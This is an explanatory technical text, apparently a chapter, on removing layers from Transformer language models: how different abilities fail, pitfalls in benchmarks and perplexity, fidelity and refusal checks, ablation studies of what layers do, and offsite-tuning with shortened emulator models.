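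Without repair, the average loss per token jumped at about the same point where the exam scores fell. With repair, it rose slowly and steadily, even where MMLU collapsed, and in Llama-2-70B it continued to do so until at least 80% of the layers were gone. Gromov and colleagues leave open why repair smooths one curve and not the other. This may be partly because a multiple-choice score falls only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. The right option's lead can shrink steadily as many layers are removed, with little effect on the score until many answers change at once.

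The gentle loss curve is also less reassuring than it looks. The loss is divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so 1 corresponds to guessing uniformly among all tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, doubling the perplexity raises this figure by only 0.07. The models were also repaired and tested on the same dataset, C4, though on separate passages.

An engineer who sweeps the drop rate without repairing the model may reject a rate that would have worked after repair. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without repair, this rule did badly even after small cuts, but with repair it nearly matched removing the block chosen by angular distance.

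### Long answers fail first

Not every test had a flat stretch. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) began to fall as soon as layers were removed. MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so longer output alone does not explain the declines. But the full model scored only about 43% on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly, which makes this a weak test of long reasoning.

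Later studies used models trained to reason at length, which normally do better when they may write more before answering. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B. They raised the limit in steps from 512 to 8,192 tokens to see whether accuracy still rose. Their hardest test was AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students with 30 problems a year.

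After two or three layers were removed, Qwen3-8B gained little from writing more, and its scores dropped sharply. The other model lost most of that benefit after losing one layer. MMLU scores fell only gradually over the same cuts. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect of removing one layer from Qwen3-8B. They write in their introduction that AIME accuracy collapsed, but in their detailed results the model largely kept its gains. Their later figure of 48% with one layer removed, averaged over three removal methods, fits the detailed results better. With 10% of the layers removed, accuracy was near zero.

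Many of the failures were loops. One shortened copy of s1.1-7B correctly found the prime number 17, then repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83521−17. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. By this measure, 10% of the intact Qwen3-8B's answers looped, rising to 40% when they deleted the layer with the lowest Block Influence and 100% when they deleted the lowest two. Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops, but errors remained. On the problem about 17, the fine-tuned copy settled on the prime 11 and answered 5 instead of the correct 110. Even full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples left models with two or three missing layers far below the original.

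The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to contain an error that ruins it. Suppose a model makes one such error per 10,000 tokens on average. A 5,000-token answer then has a 61% chance of avoiding one. If deleting layers triples the error rate, that chance falls to 22%, while a one-token answer is still almost always right.

That can't be the whole explanation, because shortened models also fail at arithmetic problems with a one-digit answer. Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of the reply. They removed about a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned each model on answers that the full model had written. They made GSM8K easier for the models by training all the weights on its own practice problems.

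| Test | Full model | About 25% of layers removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums, average of three models | 72.5% | 29% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The repaired GSM8K scores slightly overstate the benefit of the repair, because they are the best reached at any point in training, measured on the test questions themselves. The researchers also had another model classify 100 wrong answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from a repaired copy. The number with only logic errors barely changed, from 67 to 66, but the number with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. For example, one shortened model worked out that 32 chickens each lay six eggs a day, but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192.

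Coding ability declines in a similar way. Removing a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's layers roughly halved its ability to supply a missing closing bracket, and repair recovered only 9.5 points. Summarising held up better when single layers were removed, but when a quarter of Llama's layers were removed, the result depended on the repair. One repaired copy kept 86% of the original's score and another kept 3%.

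More repair of the same kind may not help much overall. With about ten times the data and computation, a shortened Qwen model rose from 33% to 54% of its original GSM8K score, but its average over four generation tests rose only from 46.8% to 48.0% because other skills declined. Recovery is possible with enough resources. NVIDIA's 16-layer Llama recovered after further training on mathematics and code, but when Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the public version from before that training, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K.

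These results show a rough order in which abilities fail as layers are removed. The ability to do long competition mathematics can be lost after removing one to three layers, or about 3% to 8% of the stack. School mathematics and code also start to decline with the first deletions, but more slowly. With two layers removed, Llama and Qwen kept about 85% to 90% of their average score on generation tests. Losses in school mathematics and code are severe when 25% of the layers are removed. Multiple-choice knowledge can survive the removal of 20% to 55% of the layers.

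The loss of accuracy can cancel the gain in speed. On average, the repaired Llama in the table needs 1.54 times as many attempts per correct GSM8K answer as the original (79.3/51.5). If its attempts are the same length and run 1.3 times as fast, each correct answer takes about 18% more time than with the original.

### Results from current models

In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) tested three recent open mixture-of-experts models in November 2026. Such models use only a few of their parallel MLPs (experts) for each token. Song and Zheng chose the layers by greedy removal and did not repair the models afterwards. To separate problems that a model rarely solves from those it never solves, they gave each model 2,048 attempts at every mathematics problem and 512 at every coding problem. They call the share of problems a model solved at least once its *coverage*.

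| Model | Layers kept | Weights left, in billions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 45 of 47 (96%) | 28.7 of 29.9 | 27 of 30 AIME problems |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 24 of 30 (80%) | 20.3 of 25.2 | No AIME or coding problem |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28 of 40 (70%) | 24.6 of 34.7 | 3 of 30 AIME problems (full model 29) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20 of 40 (50%) | 17.8 of 34.7 | 9.4% of the full model's, over four tests |
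| GLM-4.7-Flash | 23 of 47 (49%) | 14.7 of 29.9 | 5.4% of the full model's, over four tests |

These figures are generous, since few users will ask 2,048 times. At 70% retention, the Qwen model solved an AIME problem in about 0.4% of single attempts. The Gemma result doesn't show what a light cut would do, because the researchers removed its layers six at a time and the mildest cut they tried kept 80% of them. The choice of layers mattered even at 96% retention. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 27 AIME problems when they removed the layers that greedy search picked, but 3 when they removed two late layers instead.

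Shorter answers do not mean that a shortened model is working better. With 30% of its layers removed, the Qwen model wrote an average of 7,806 tokens per AIME answer, close to the limit of 8,192. Doubling that limit raised the number of AIME problems solved in 2,048 tries only from three to five. With 60% removed, the average fell to 1,564 tokens, but the model solved nothing in 512 tries.

Removing experts looks much better than removing layers for saving memory in a model of this type. With half of its experts gone, the Qwen model kept all of its coverage and had 18.5 billion weights, nearly the same number as with half of its layers gone. But removing experts didn't reduce the work per token. The model still used 2.94 billion weights for each token, while the copy with half the layers used 1.73 billion.

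### Why multiple-choice scores can mislead

Testers usually score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the right answer only has to be more probable than three others. When the model writes its own answer, each correct token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights from Qwen3-8B. They tested the same questions in two formats, picking an option and writing the answer. Of the questions that the full model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer write the answer for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English. The size of the effect may not carry over to layer dropping, which removes whole layers.

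The correct first token usually ranked high in these cases, with a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens. Across all the questions in one test, pruning reduced the share that the model got right with its top-ranked output from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share it got right at least once in ten samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Strict marking may explain some of the loss. In one example, the full model dated the discovery of the Azores to around 1427, and the researchers marked the pruned model wrong for dating it to the 15th century.

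Su and colleagues found that removing layers can skew results on yes/no tests by shifting a model's general leaning towards one answer. This moved BoolQ scores by 20 points or more with no matching change on other tasks, so they left BoolQ out of their average.

### Perplexity depends on the text

Perplexity has no floor at guessing level and no answer options, so it detects damage that a multiple-choice test misses. But its value belongs to one text collection. These are results from Ding and colleagues for LLaMA-3-8B, without repair, using their Shapley-style choice of layers:

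| Layers removed | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 46 | 25 |
| 9 | 45 | 70 | 33 |
| 12 | 305 | 174 | 66 |

Between nine and twelve layers, perplexity doubles on web pages (C4) but rises almost sevenfold on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). An engineer who tested only on C4 might therefore accept a cut that makes the model much worse on WikiText-2.

A limit on how many layers can be removed from one model doesn't carry over to another. With nine layers removed by Block Influence, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 82 for LLaMA-2-7B and 2,550 for LLaMA-3-8B, although both have 32 layers. However, comparing perplexity between models is risky if they split text into different tokens.

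### Measuring fidelity

Two models can both score 70% and still agree on as few as 40% of the questions, because each may fail where the other succeeds. Song and Zheng saw a milder case when they removed 80% of the experts from the Qwen model. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science problems, the number solved at least once rose from 226 to 235. The pruned model had gained 23 problems and lost 14. (They caution that differences in marking affect their Minerva results.)

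An engineer can check whether a shortened model still behaves like the original by running both over the same text and averaging the KL divergence over all token positions, with the original as the teacher. The average is zero only if the two models' predictions match at every position. Su and colleagues show that the divergence grows with the square of the error in the residual stream when that error is small, so halving the error cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

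Measures of direction are too lenient here because they ignore length. *FinerCut* (2024) notes this drawback when comparing ways to measure changes in a model's outputs. For example, the scores (2, 1) and (4, 2) for two words have an angular distance of zero, but they give the first word probabilities of 73% and 88%, respectively, a KL divergence of 0.083.

The second measure is agreement, the share of prompts on which both models give the same answer, right or wrong. It is easier to interpret than KL divergence but less sensitive. In the tea-and-coffee model, agreement is perfect even though the probabilities changed. An engineer needs both figures, measured on the kind of prompts that users will send.

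Refusals need a separate test. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, follow a format and stop when it has finished. These behaviors depend on the same layers as the model's other abilities, but neither MMLU nor perplexity measures them. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing one layer from Mistral-7B made it keep writing after a valid answer without hurting its task scores. A simple check is to give the shortened model prompts that the original refuses and harmless prompts that it answers, then count how many responses switch between refusal and answer in each direction. This check should come after the repair training, since training on ordinary web text may weaken refusals further.

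### Would a smaller model do better?

Often the alternative to a shortened model is a smaller one from the same family. Song and Zheng made that comparison for narrowing instead of layer dropping. They cut the MLPs of Qwen3.5-9B to the width of those in Qwen3.5-4B, which removes a quarter of their width and leaves roughly 7.8 billion weights. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| Test | Narrowed 9B model | Original 4B model |
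|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 12.1% | 45.2% |
| Minerva | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 59.8% | 78.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 16.3% | 34.5% |

The original 4B model won every test at about half the size. A 9B model with a quarter of its layers removed would probably do no better, because removing a quarter of the 4B model's layers preserved less mathematical coverage than removing a quarter of its MLP width. However, none of the cut models were repaired. Large-scale distillation can repair shortened models well enough for NVIDIA and Mistral to release them as products.

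Without that kind of budget, a model trained at the smaller size is the better default. Shortening makes more sense if no smaller version exists, or if the copy has to behave like a particular model, such as a company's own fine-tuned system.

### Setting the rate

1. Write down the purpose and a tolerance before testing, for example "at least 1.1 times as fast, and no more than three points lost on our support questions". The speed target fixes the smallest useful cut. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.1 times as fast means removing about three or four layers.
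2. Check that the test can detect the tolerated loss. A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.
3. Sweep the rate. Try one, two, four, six and eight layers, choose the layers afresh each time, and add points wherever the curve bends.
4. Apply the intended repair at every point. For an emulator, vary the amount of repair as well, since more isn't always better.
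5. Test each repaired model on tasks that played no part in choosing or repairing it. Include long written answers if users will ask for them, both measures of fidelity, and the refusal check. Record the time per correct answer as well as the time per token.
6. Find the first rate that breaks the tolerance and go back at least one step. Accuracy can collapse within a layer or two, as it did with Block Influence on Llama-3.1-8B, so a rate right at the edge leaves no room for a slightly different kind of text.
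7. Run the same tests on the best smaller model available. If it meets the tolerance at the same speed, use it instead.

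## What removing layers shows about how the original model works

Deleting a layer is also a way to study the original model. In an experiment called an ablation, researchers run the same text through the intact model and through a version with a layer missing or altered, then compare the outputs. They usually skip the repair because it could hide what the missing layer contributed.

The main studies agree that most models tolerate losing a middle layer, but few tolerate losing the first. They agree much less on what this shows about the layers themselves.

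### Deleting one layer or swapping two

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They either deleted one layer or swapped it with the next one. On a million tokens of varied text, they measured the altered model's KL divergence from the intact model, how often the top predictions matched, and the change in entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words.

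The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, since deleting or moving it was catastrophic. Without that layer in place, the model spread probability across many words instead of always favoring the same one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

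Lad and colleagues think the first layer works as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the next layer receives bare word vectors, which it never received in training.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The same is true of the tea-and-coffee model, which gives "tea" a probability of 83% when intact. Running layer 3 before layer 2 produces a final vector of (4.4, 3.1) and lowers that probability to 79%, while deleting layer 2 raises it to 92% and deleting layer 3 lowers it to 73%. After a swap, both layers still add their updates, which are only slightly wrong in size.

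GPT-2 tolerated these changes better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect two causes, but their tests can't separate them. GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which may have built in spare capacity, and its layers are smaller, so deleting one removes fewer weights. Because layer size varies between models, comparing them by the number of layers removed can mislead.

From these and other measurements they propose four overlapping stages:

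1. The earliest layers join word fragments into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. The layers up to about the middle build up information about the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. Later layers turn that information into candidate next words. Neurons that raise the probability of particular words become common from the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth.
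4. The last layers remove leftovers and adjust the model's confidence. Neurons that lower the probability of particular words outnumber the others there.

In the third stage, many neurons seem to jointly predict the next token. A classifier that read a group of neurons predicted whether the next token ended in "-ing" more accurately than one that read any single neuron. If each prediction combines many contributions, losing a few would seldom change it, which would explain why deleting a single layer does so little. The authors call their evidence tentative, and averaging over a million tokens may hide the effect of layers that matter only for certain kinds of word.

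### Shuffling, looping and running layers side by side

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed many layers at once. They worked mainly with LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. The outer layers ran as normal while the middle ones were subject to one of six changes. For LLaMA they rescaled five benchmarks so that guessing scored 0 and the full model 1, then took the median. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

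| Change to the middle layers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Run them all on the same input, average the results, feed the average back in, three times over | Least harm |
| Run them in random order | Nearly as good |
| Run them in reverse order | Worse than random order |
| Run them all on the same input once and average the results | Worse than reverse order |
| Skip them | Worse again |
| Replace each one with a copy of the central layer | Quick fall to guessing |

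Skipping the middle layers hurt performance more than shuffling them, so the layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Replacing them all with copies of one middle layer hurt performance most, which indicates that they don't all do the same thing. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that the middle layers read and write the residual stream in a common format but are not redundant, because they compute different things.

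Some of the damage in the copying test may come from the repetition rather than from missing functions. Adding the same layer's update many times can push the residual stream far in one direction, and the researchers did find that the vectors drifted away from their usual range.

Results were similar in Mistral-7B, and in larger LLaMA-2 models when compared by the share of layers skipped. Pythia-6.9B's performance dropped more, especially when its layers were reordered.

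Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were among the fastest to fall. In one problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, a LLaMA model whose middle layers ran in parallel set up the right calculations but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and 42 × 3 as 142 instead of 126. Sun, Pickett and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on running the layers in sequence. The example is equally consistent with the explanation that small errors can make an arithmetic answer wrong when they would not change the answer to a commonsense question.

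### Do late layers build on each other?

A stack of layers can solve a problem in steps only if later layers use what earlier ones worked out. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested for this in Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer and recorded how much the update of each later layer changed:

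$$\text{change in layer } l = \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l \rVert_2}{\lVert u_l \rVert_2}$$

Here $u_l$ is the layer's update in the intact model and $\bar u_l$ is its update when the earlier layer is skipped. In the tea-and-coffee model, layer 3 normally adds (0.6, 0) but adds only (0.4, 0) without layer 2, so the relative change is one third. The final measure is the largest relative change over all tokens and problems, so a layer needed only occasionally would still show up.

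In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half barely altered what later layers did, but it affected the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Skipping a second-half layer only up to a chosen token had almost no effect on the tokens after that point, unless the layer was one of a few at the very top.

The first half of the model seems to gather information that later tokens can reuse, while the second half adjusts the probabilities for the current word in largely separate steps. The logit lens supports this. It applies the output head to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the model ended there, and its top words begin to match the final ones at about the midpoint.

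Csordás and colleagues also checked whether models use more layers on harder problems. They calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered, using 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of chained factual questions. The average did not rise with difficulty.

A further experiment fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the smaller one's computation over more layers. The comparison took 80 days of processor time and covers only one pair of models.

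Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Layers before about layer 40 hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens, but after that all the previous results seemed to matter. The second half of this model therefore does more than refine the answer.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of the work using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. A model's effective depth is the point where its layers stop building new features and start refining the prediction. Effective depth stayed at roughly the same share of all layers across model sizes, and neither reasoning training nor harder questions clearly increased it.

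However, the point where a model shifts from building to refining depends heavily on how it is measured. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, it comes at 73% of the depth if defined as where updates start to reinforce the residual stream instead of erasing parts of it, and at 91% or 94% by two versions of the logit lens. For DeepSeek's smallest model, one of those versions gave 75% on commonsense questions and 7% on GSM8K. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are unstable. The broad shift has now appeared in several models, but these percentages are too unreliable for deciding where to cut.

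In the previous section, mathematics failed first as layers were removed, which seems to conflict with the idea that hard problems don't use more layers. This is probably because refining a prediction can change the answer. The choice between 126 and 142, for example, depends on small adjustments to a few probabilities.

### Does normalisation make deep layers weak?

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, offer a cause for weak deep layers. They report that nearly half the layers in current models are less effective than expected, and that the problem appears in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They blame the position of layer normalisation, the step that rescales a vector to a standard size. A layer part $f$ can include the step in two places:

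$$\text{Post-LN: } \; x' = \text{LN}(x + f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pre-LN: } \; x' = x + f(\text{LN}(x))$$

The 2017 Transformer used Post-LN. Most later models use Pre-LN, which lets the stream grow.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of the growth. Suppose every update $u_l$ has length 1 and the directions are random and independent. The cross terms then average to zero, which leaves

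$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_1 + \dots + u_L \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_l \rVert_2^2 = L$$

The stream's length after $L$ layers is therefore about $\sqrt{L}$, which is 2 after 4 layers and 8 after 64. The next update, of length 1, is half as long as the stream after 4 layers and one eighth as long after 64. If that update is at right angles to the stream, the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.89 for the shallow layer and 0.99 for the deep one. Block Influence would give the deep layer a much lower importance score even if its update carried just as much information.

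A deep layer could keep its influence by writing larger updates, and layers in real models do this to some extent. But Csordás and colleagues note that most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that works against this. Sun, Song and colleagues describe the variance in real models as growing exponentially, much faster than in the simple derivation. To counter this growth, they multiply the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$.

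Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, trained Post-LN and Pre-LN versions of BERT while randomly skipping half of the layers. The Post-LN version lost much of its quality, and its training broke down at a higher learning rate. The Pre-LN version ended only slightly worse than it did without skipping.

As training went on, the upper layers of the Pre-LN model also changed their input less and less, which did not happen with Post-LN. Zhang and He took this as a sign that successive layers refine the same estimate. But they dropped layers during training, so the result shows how well a model learns with layers missing, not how well a trained model performs after layers are removed.

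Normalisation can't be the whole explanation for that survival. Standard BERT uses Post-LN, yet BERT-Large's performance declined gradually when Sun, Pickett and colleagues skipped its middle layers, and a smaller BERT lost little performance when Sajjad and colleagues removed its top layers. Both groups fine-tuned BERT after the change, which must have helped. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models used their depth better when they gained their layers gradually during training, but that the proposed remedy, rescaling the normalised inputs, brought no improvement.

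Pre-LN models also differ in how similar their layers' inputs are. Yun and colleagues compared the vectors entering every pair of layers, using 128 passages of web text. The average cosine similarity, calculated from their published score, was 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.52 in OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and 0.62 to 0.64 in two Qwen3 models. In the first three models, similarity fades with distance and is mostly between neighbouring layers, while in the Qwen3 models it extends across much of the stack.

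Yun and colleagues caution that two layers with similar inputs may have different functions. A few very large entries that persist from layer to layer would be enough to make all the vectors look similar. It is safer to check a result from Llama on Qwen before treating it as a fact about Transformers.

### When a harmless deletion misleads

A layer can do more in the original model than the small effect of removing it suggests, even when that effect is measured accurately.

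When a layer is deleted, later layers may compensate for its absence. A researcher can detect this by subtracting the layer's update from the final vector, with every later update held fixed, and comparing the result with a real deletion. In the tea-and-coffee model, layer 2 adds (0, 1). Subtracting only that from the final vector (4.6, 3) leaves (4.6, 2), which raises the lead of "tea" from 1.6 to 2.6. Actually deleting layer 2 gives (4.4, 2) and a lead of 2.4, because layer 3 then adds 0.2 less to "tea". Layer 3 has therefore offset a fifth of the change. If a later layer offset all of it, deleting layer 2 would appear harmless even though layer 2 normally adds 1 to "coffee".

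When later layers make up for a removed layer, researchers call it self-repair. Lad and colleagues cite earlier findings of self-repair as a sign that models contain parallel routes to the same result. Su and colleagues tested whether it explains the extra damage from removing two nearby layers together. How much of a removed update the later layers put back was barely related to the extra damage, with a rank correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.72 for the distance between the layers.

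Two layers can also compensate for each other's removal. Suppose layer A raises the right word's score by 2, and layer B does the same only if the score is still low. Deleting either layer alone doesn't change the final score, because the other still raises it by 2, but deleting both makes the model miss the word. Removing one layer at a time would therefore make both look useless.

Removing a layer may seem harmless because the test doesn't depend on that layer. When Su and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B, greedy search took out middle layers, while Block Influence took out deep ones. The greedy copy had much better perplexity on Wikipedia text, which on its own would make the middle layers look expendable. But on WinoGrande, a test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to, the greedy copy scored 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Block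 Influence copy scored 71.1%, almost as high as the full model's 73.2%.

A large drop in score after removing layers can also mislead about what the model has lost. One shortened Qwen3-14B in the same study scored 23.4% on MMLU, compared with 80.8% for the original, but it put only 6% of its probability on the four answer letters and chose A for 80% of the questions. It may have lost the answer format and kept many of the facts. The greedy copies of Llama and Qwen3-14B are better evidence of lost knowledge, since they put at least 80% of their probability on the letters and still did little better than guessing.

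### What a sound ablation needs

Removing layers together and testing more than one ability would fix several of these problems. The tests should include plain text, factual questions, arithmetic and long written answers, and someone should read a sample of the failures to see whether the errors are in knowledge or format. Joint removals should cover at least every pair of the layers in question. A 32-layer model has at most 496 such pairs, which would take about ten minutes of computing at the speed Su and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B.

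Deletion also needs a control. Taking out a layer removes two things at once: whatever it computes for this particular token, and any constant amount that it adds to every token. Later layers have come to depend on that constant. The control keeps it by replacing the layer's update with its average over many texts, $\bar f_l$:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \bar f_l$$

Suppose a layer adds (0, 1.0) to half of all tokens and (0, 1.4) to the rest, so that the average is (0, 1.2). Deleting the layer leaves the second number too low by 1.0 or 1.4. The control, which adds the average to every token instead, leaves it off by only 0.2. If the model works well with the average in place, deletion hurt mostly because that constant was missing. If the model still fails, it needs the differences between tokens that the layer was computing.

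Lad and colleagues deleted layers outright so that the results would be comparable with their layer swaps. Their finding that the first layer is indispensable may therefore partly reflect the loss of a constant that the layer normally adds. Csordás and colleagues used averages in a different test. They replaced one token's whole vector with an average at a chosen layer to see how deep into the model that token was still needed. In Llama, the answers to sums stopped depending on the earlier tokens at about the middle layer.

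The average update used as a control combines very different texts, so it may be a vector that no real token produces, and this could disrupt the later layers. Taking the update from another, unrelated text avoids this problem and is a useful second check.

The way researchers combine their measurements also affects which layers look important. An average over a million tokens can hide a layer's importance if the layer is vital for only one token in a thousand. A maximum over ten problems would reveal it if such a token appeared in them, but a single odd token can also determine the maximum. Researchers can report both with little extra work.

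### Redundancy, refinement or wasted depth

Three readings of the evidence remain in play, and they predict different things:

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: several layers do the same work | Deleting one is cheap, but deleting all those that share a job is expensive. One can replace another. | Removing neighbours together costs extra. Copies of the central layer fail as replacements. |
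| Refinement: each layer nudges the same prediction a little further | Order matters little. The prediction improves steadily, and damage grows with each deletion. | Swaps do less harm than deletions. Late layers in Llama barely affect each other. |
| Poorly used depth: training leaves deep layers with too little to do | A different training method makes the same number of layers do more, and deletion then hurts more. | Gradual growth helps, but the change to normalisation has mixed results. |

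Refinement is the best-supported explanation for the upper half of Llama models, but it doesn't describe the first layer or fit Qwen 3 32B well. Layers don't seem to be redundant in the strict sense of being interchangeable, though neighbouring layers may share some of their work. Refinement and poor use of depth can both be true, since Csordás and colleagues describe the late layers as refining the prediction and consider that a waste of half the model.

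If we call removable layers a waste, we assume they could have done something more useful. Deleting layers can't test that assumption, because it only shows how a finished model uses the layers it has. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones performed better even after controlling for width, so the extra layers do improve performance.

More direct evidence comes from small models that the same researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic. They compared ordinary Transformers with MoEUT, a design that uses the same layers repeatedly. Both used more of their depth for later steps in a calculation, but the pattern was clearer in MoEUT. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy was 63% when trained to predict only the answers and 36% when also trained to predict the questions. The ordinary Transformer scored 48%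 and 41%.

Fine-tuning a trained Llama model with 3 billion weights on the same kind of problem hardly changed how it used its layers. This suggests that the pattern is set early in training rather than imposed by the architecture, although the researchers judged the use of depth by eye from a handful of examples. A firmer test would train matched models that differ only in normalisation or in how they gain their layers, then delete the same layers from each, both singly and together. If the deep layers became harder to remove and the model also got better at its tasks, the original model was using its depth poorly.

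## Making a shortened copy for outside fine-tuning

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a company's language model on patient records, but it can't share the records and the company won't share the model. Xiao and colleagues designed offsite-tuning for this situation. The hospital trains a few of the model's real layers around a shortened copy of the rest. The copy has to be good enough to train against, but poor enough that the hospital still wants the full model afterwards.

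### The exchange, step by step

1. The model owner sets aside the adapter, which in these language models is the first two and last two layers. The middle part stays private.
2. The model owner makes the emulator by keeping evenly spaced layers of the middle and, if there is enough computing power, distils it.
3. The model owner sends the adapter and the emulator to the data owner.
4. The data owner trains the adapter on the private data and leaves the emulator unchanged.
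5. The data owner sends back the trained adapter.
6. The model owner puts it into the full model in place of the original four layers.

Xiao and colleagues found that splitting the trainable layers between the two ends of the model worked much better than training the same number at one end. Adding more trainable layers did little to close the remaining gap with full fine-tuning.

The adapter for GPT-2-XL has 123 million weights. If the data owner trains LoRA corrections instead, they have to send back only 0.41 million numbers, and the full model's perplexity on Wikipedia text is about the same (14.84 with LoRA, 14.94 without).

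The data owner also needs less hardware. Fully fine-tuning GPT-2-XL ran at 957 tokens per second and took 39.9 gigabytes of memory, while offsite-tuning with LoRA ran at 6,257 tokens per second and took 7.2 gigabytes. The advertised 6.5-fold speed-up and 5.6-fold memory saving come from this comparison. But anyone short of hardware would otherwise use LoRA on the full model, which ran at 1,992 tokens per second and took 17.1 gigabytes. Compared with that, offsite-tuning with LoRA is 3.1 times as fast and reduces memory use 2.4-fold.

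Offsite-tuning keeps the training data private, but not the prompts that users must send to the model owner once the adapter is in the full model. Xiao and colleagues leave prompt privacy to other methods.

### Why a rough copy can train the adapter

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. The top two adapter layers sit above the emulator, so training them requires only a reasonable input from it. The bottom two are harder to train because their gradient must pass back through the emulator.

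The shortcuts around each layer help here. The middle of the model turns its input $x$ into $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the sum of all the updates its layers add. If the gradient at the top of the middle is $g$, the gradient at the bottom is

$$g(I + J) = g + gJ$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ holds the derivatives of $F$. The first term passes through the shortcuts unchanged however many layers are missing, so the emulator only has to approximate the second. (The gradient $g$ will itself be slightly off, since the top layers receive a different input.)

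An approximate gradient can still lower the full model's loss. Suppose the full model's gradient for two adapter weights is (4, 2) and the emulator's is (3, 3). Moving the weights by −0.01 times the emulator's gradient lowers the full model's loss by about 0.01 × (4×3 + 2×3) = 0.18, compared with about 0.20 using the true gradient.

Over thousands of steps, however, errors that always point the same way add up. The adapter may also learn to correct faults that only the emulator has, and those corrections will make the full model worse. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the method is unclear, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

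### Three conditions

Xiao and colleagues compare four scores on the data owner's task. *Zero-shot performance* is the score of the untouched full model, *emulator performance* is that of the emulator with its trained adapter, and *plug-in performance* is that of the full model with the same adapter. *Full fine-tuning performance* is what the model owner could reach by training the whole model on the private data. Offsite-tuning works if:

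- plug-in performance is better than zero-shot performance, since otherwise the tuning was pointless;
- plug-in performance is better than emulator performance, since otherwise the data owner could keep the emulator and do without the full model;
- plug-in performance is close to full fine-tuning performance, so that privacy costs little quality.

The *emulator gap* is plug-in performance minus emulator performance or, for perplexity, emulator perplexity minus plug-in perplexity. The next section discusses whether a wide gap means that the full model is protected.

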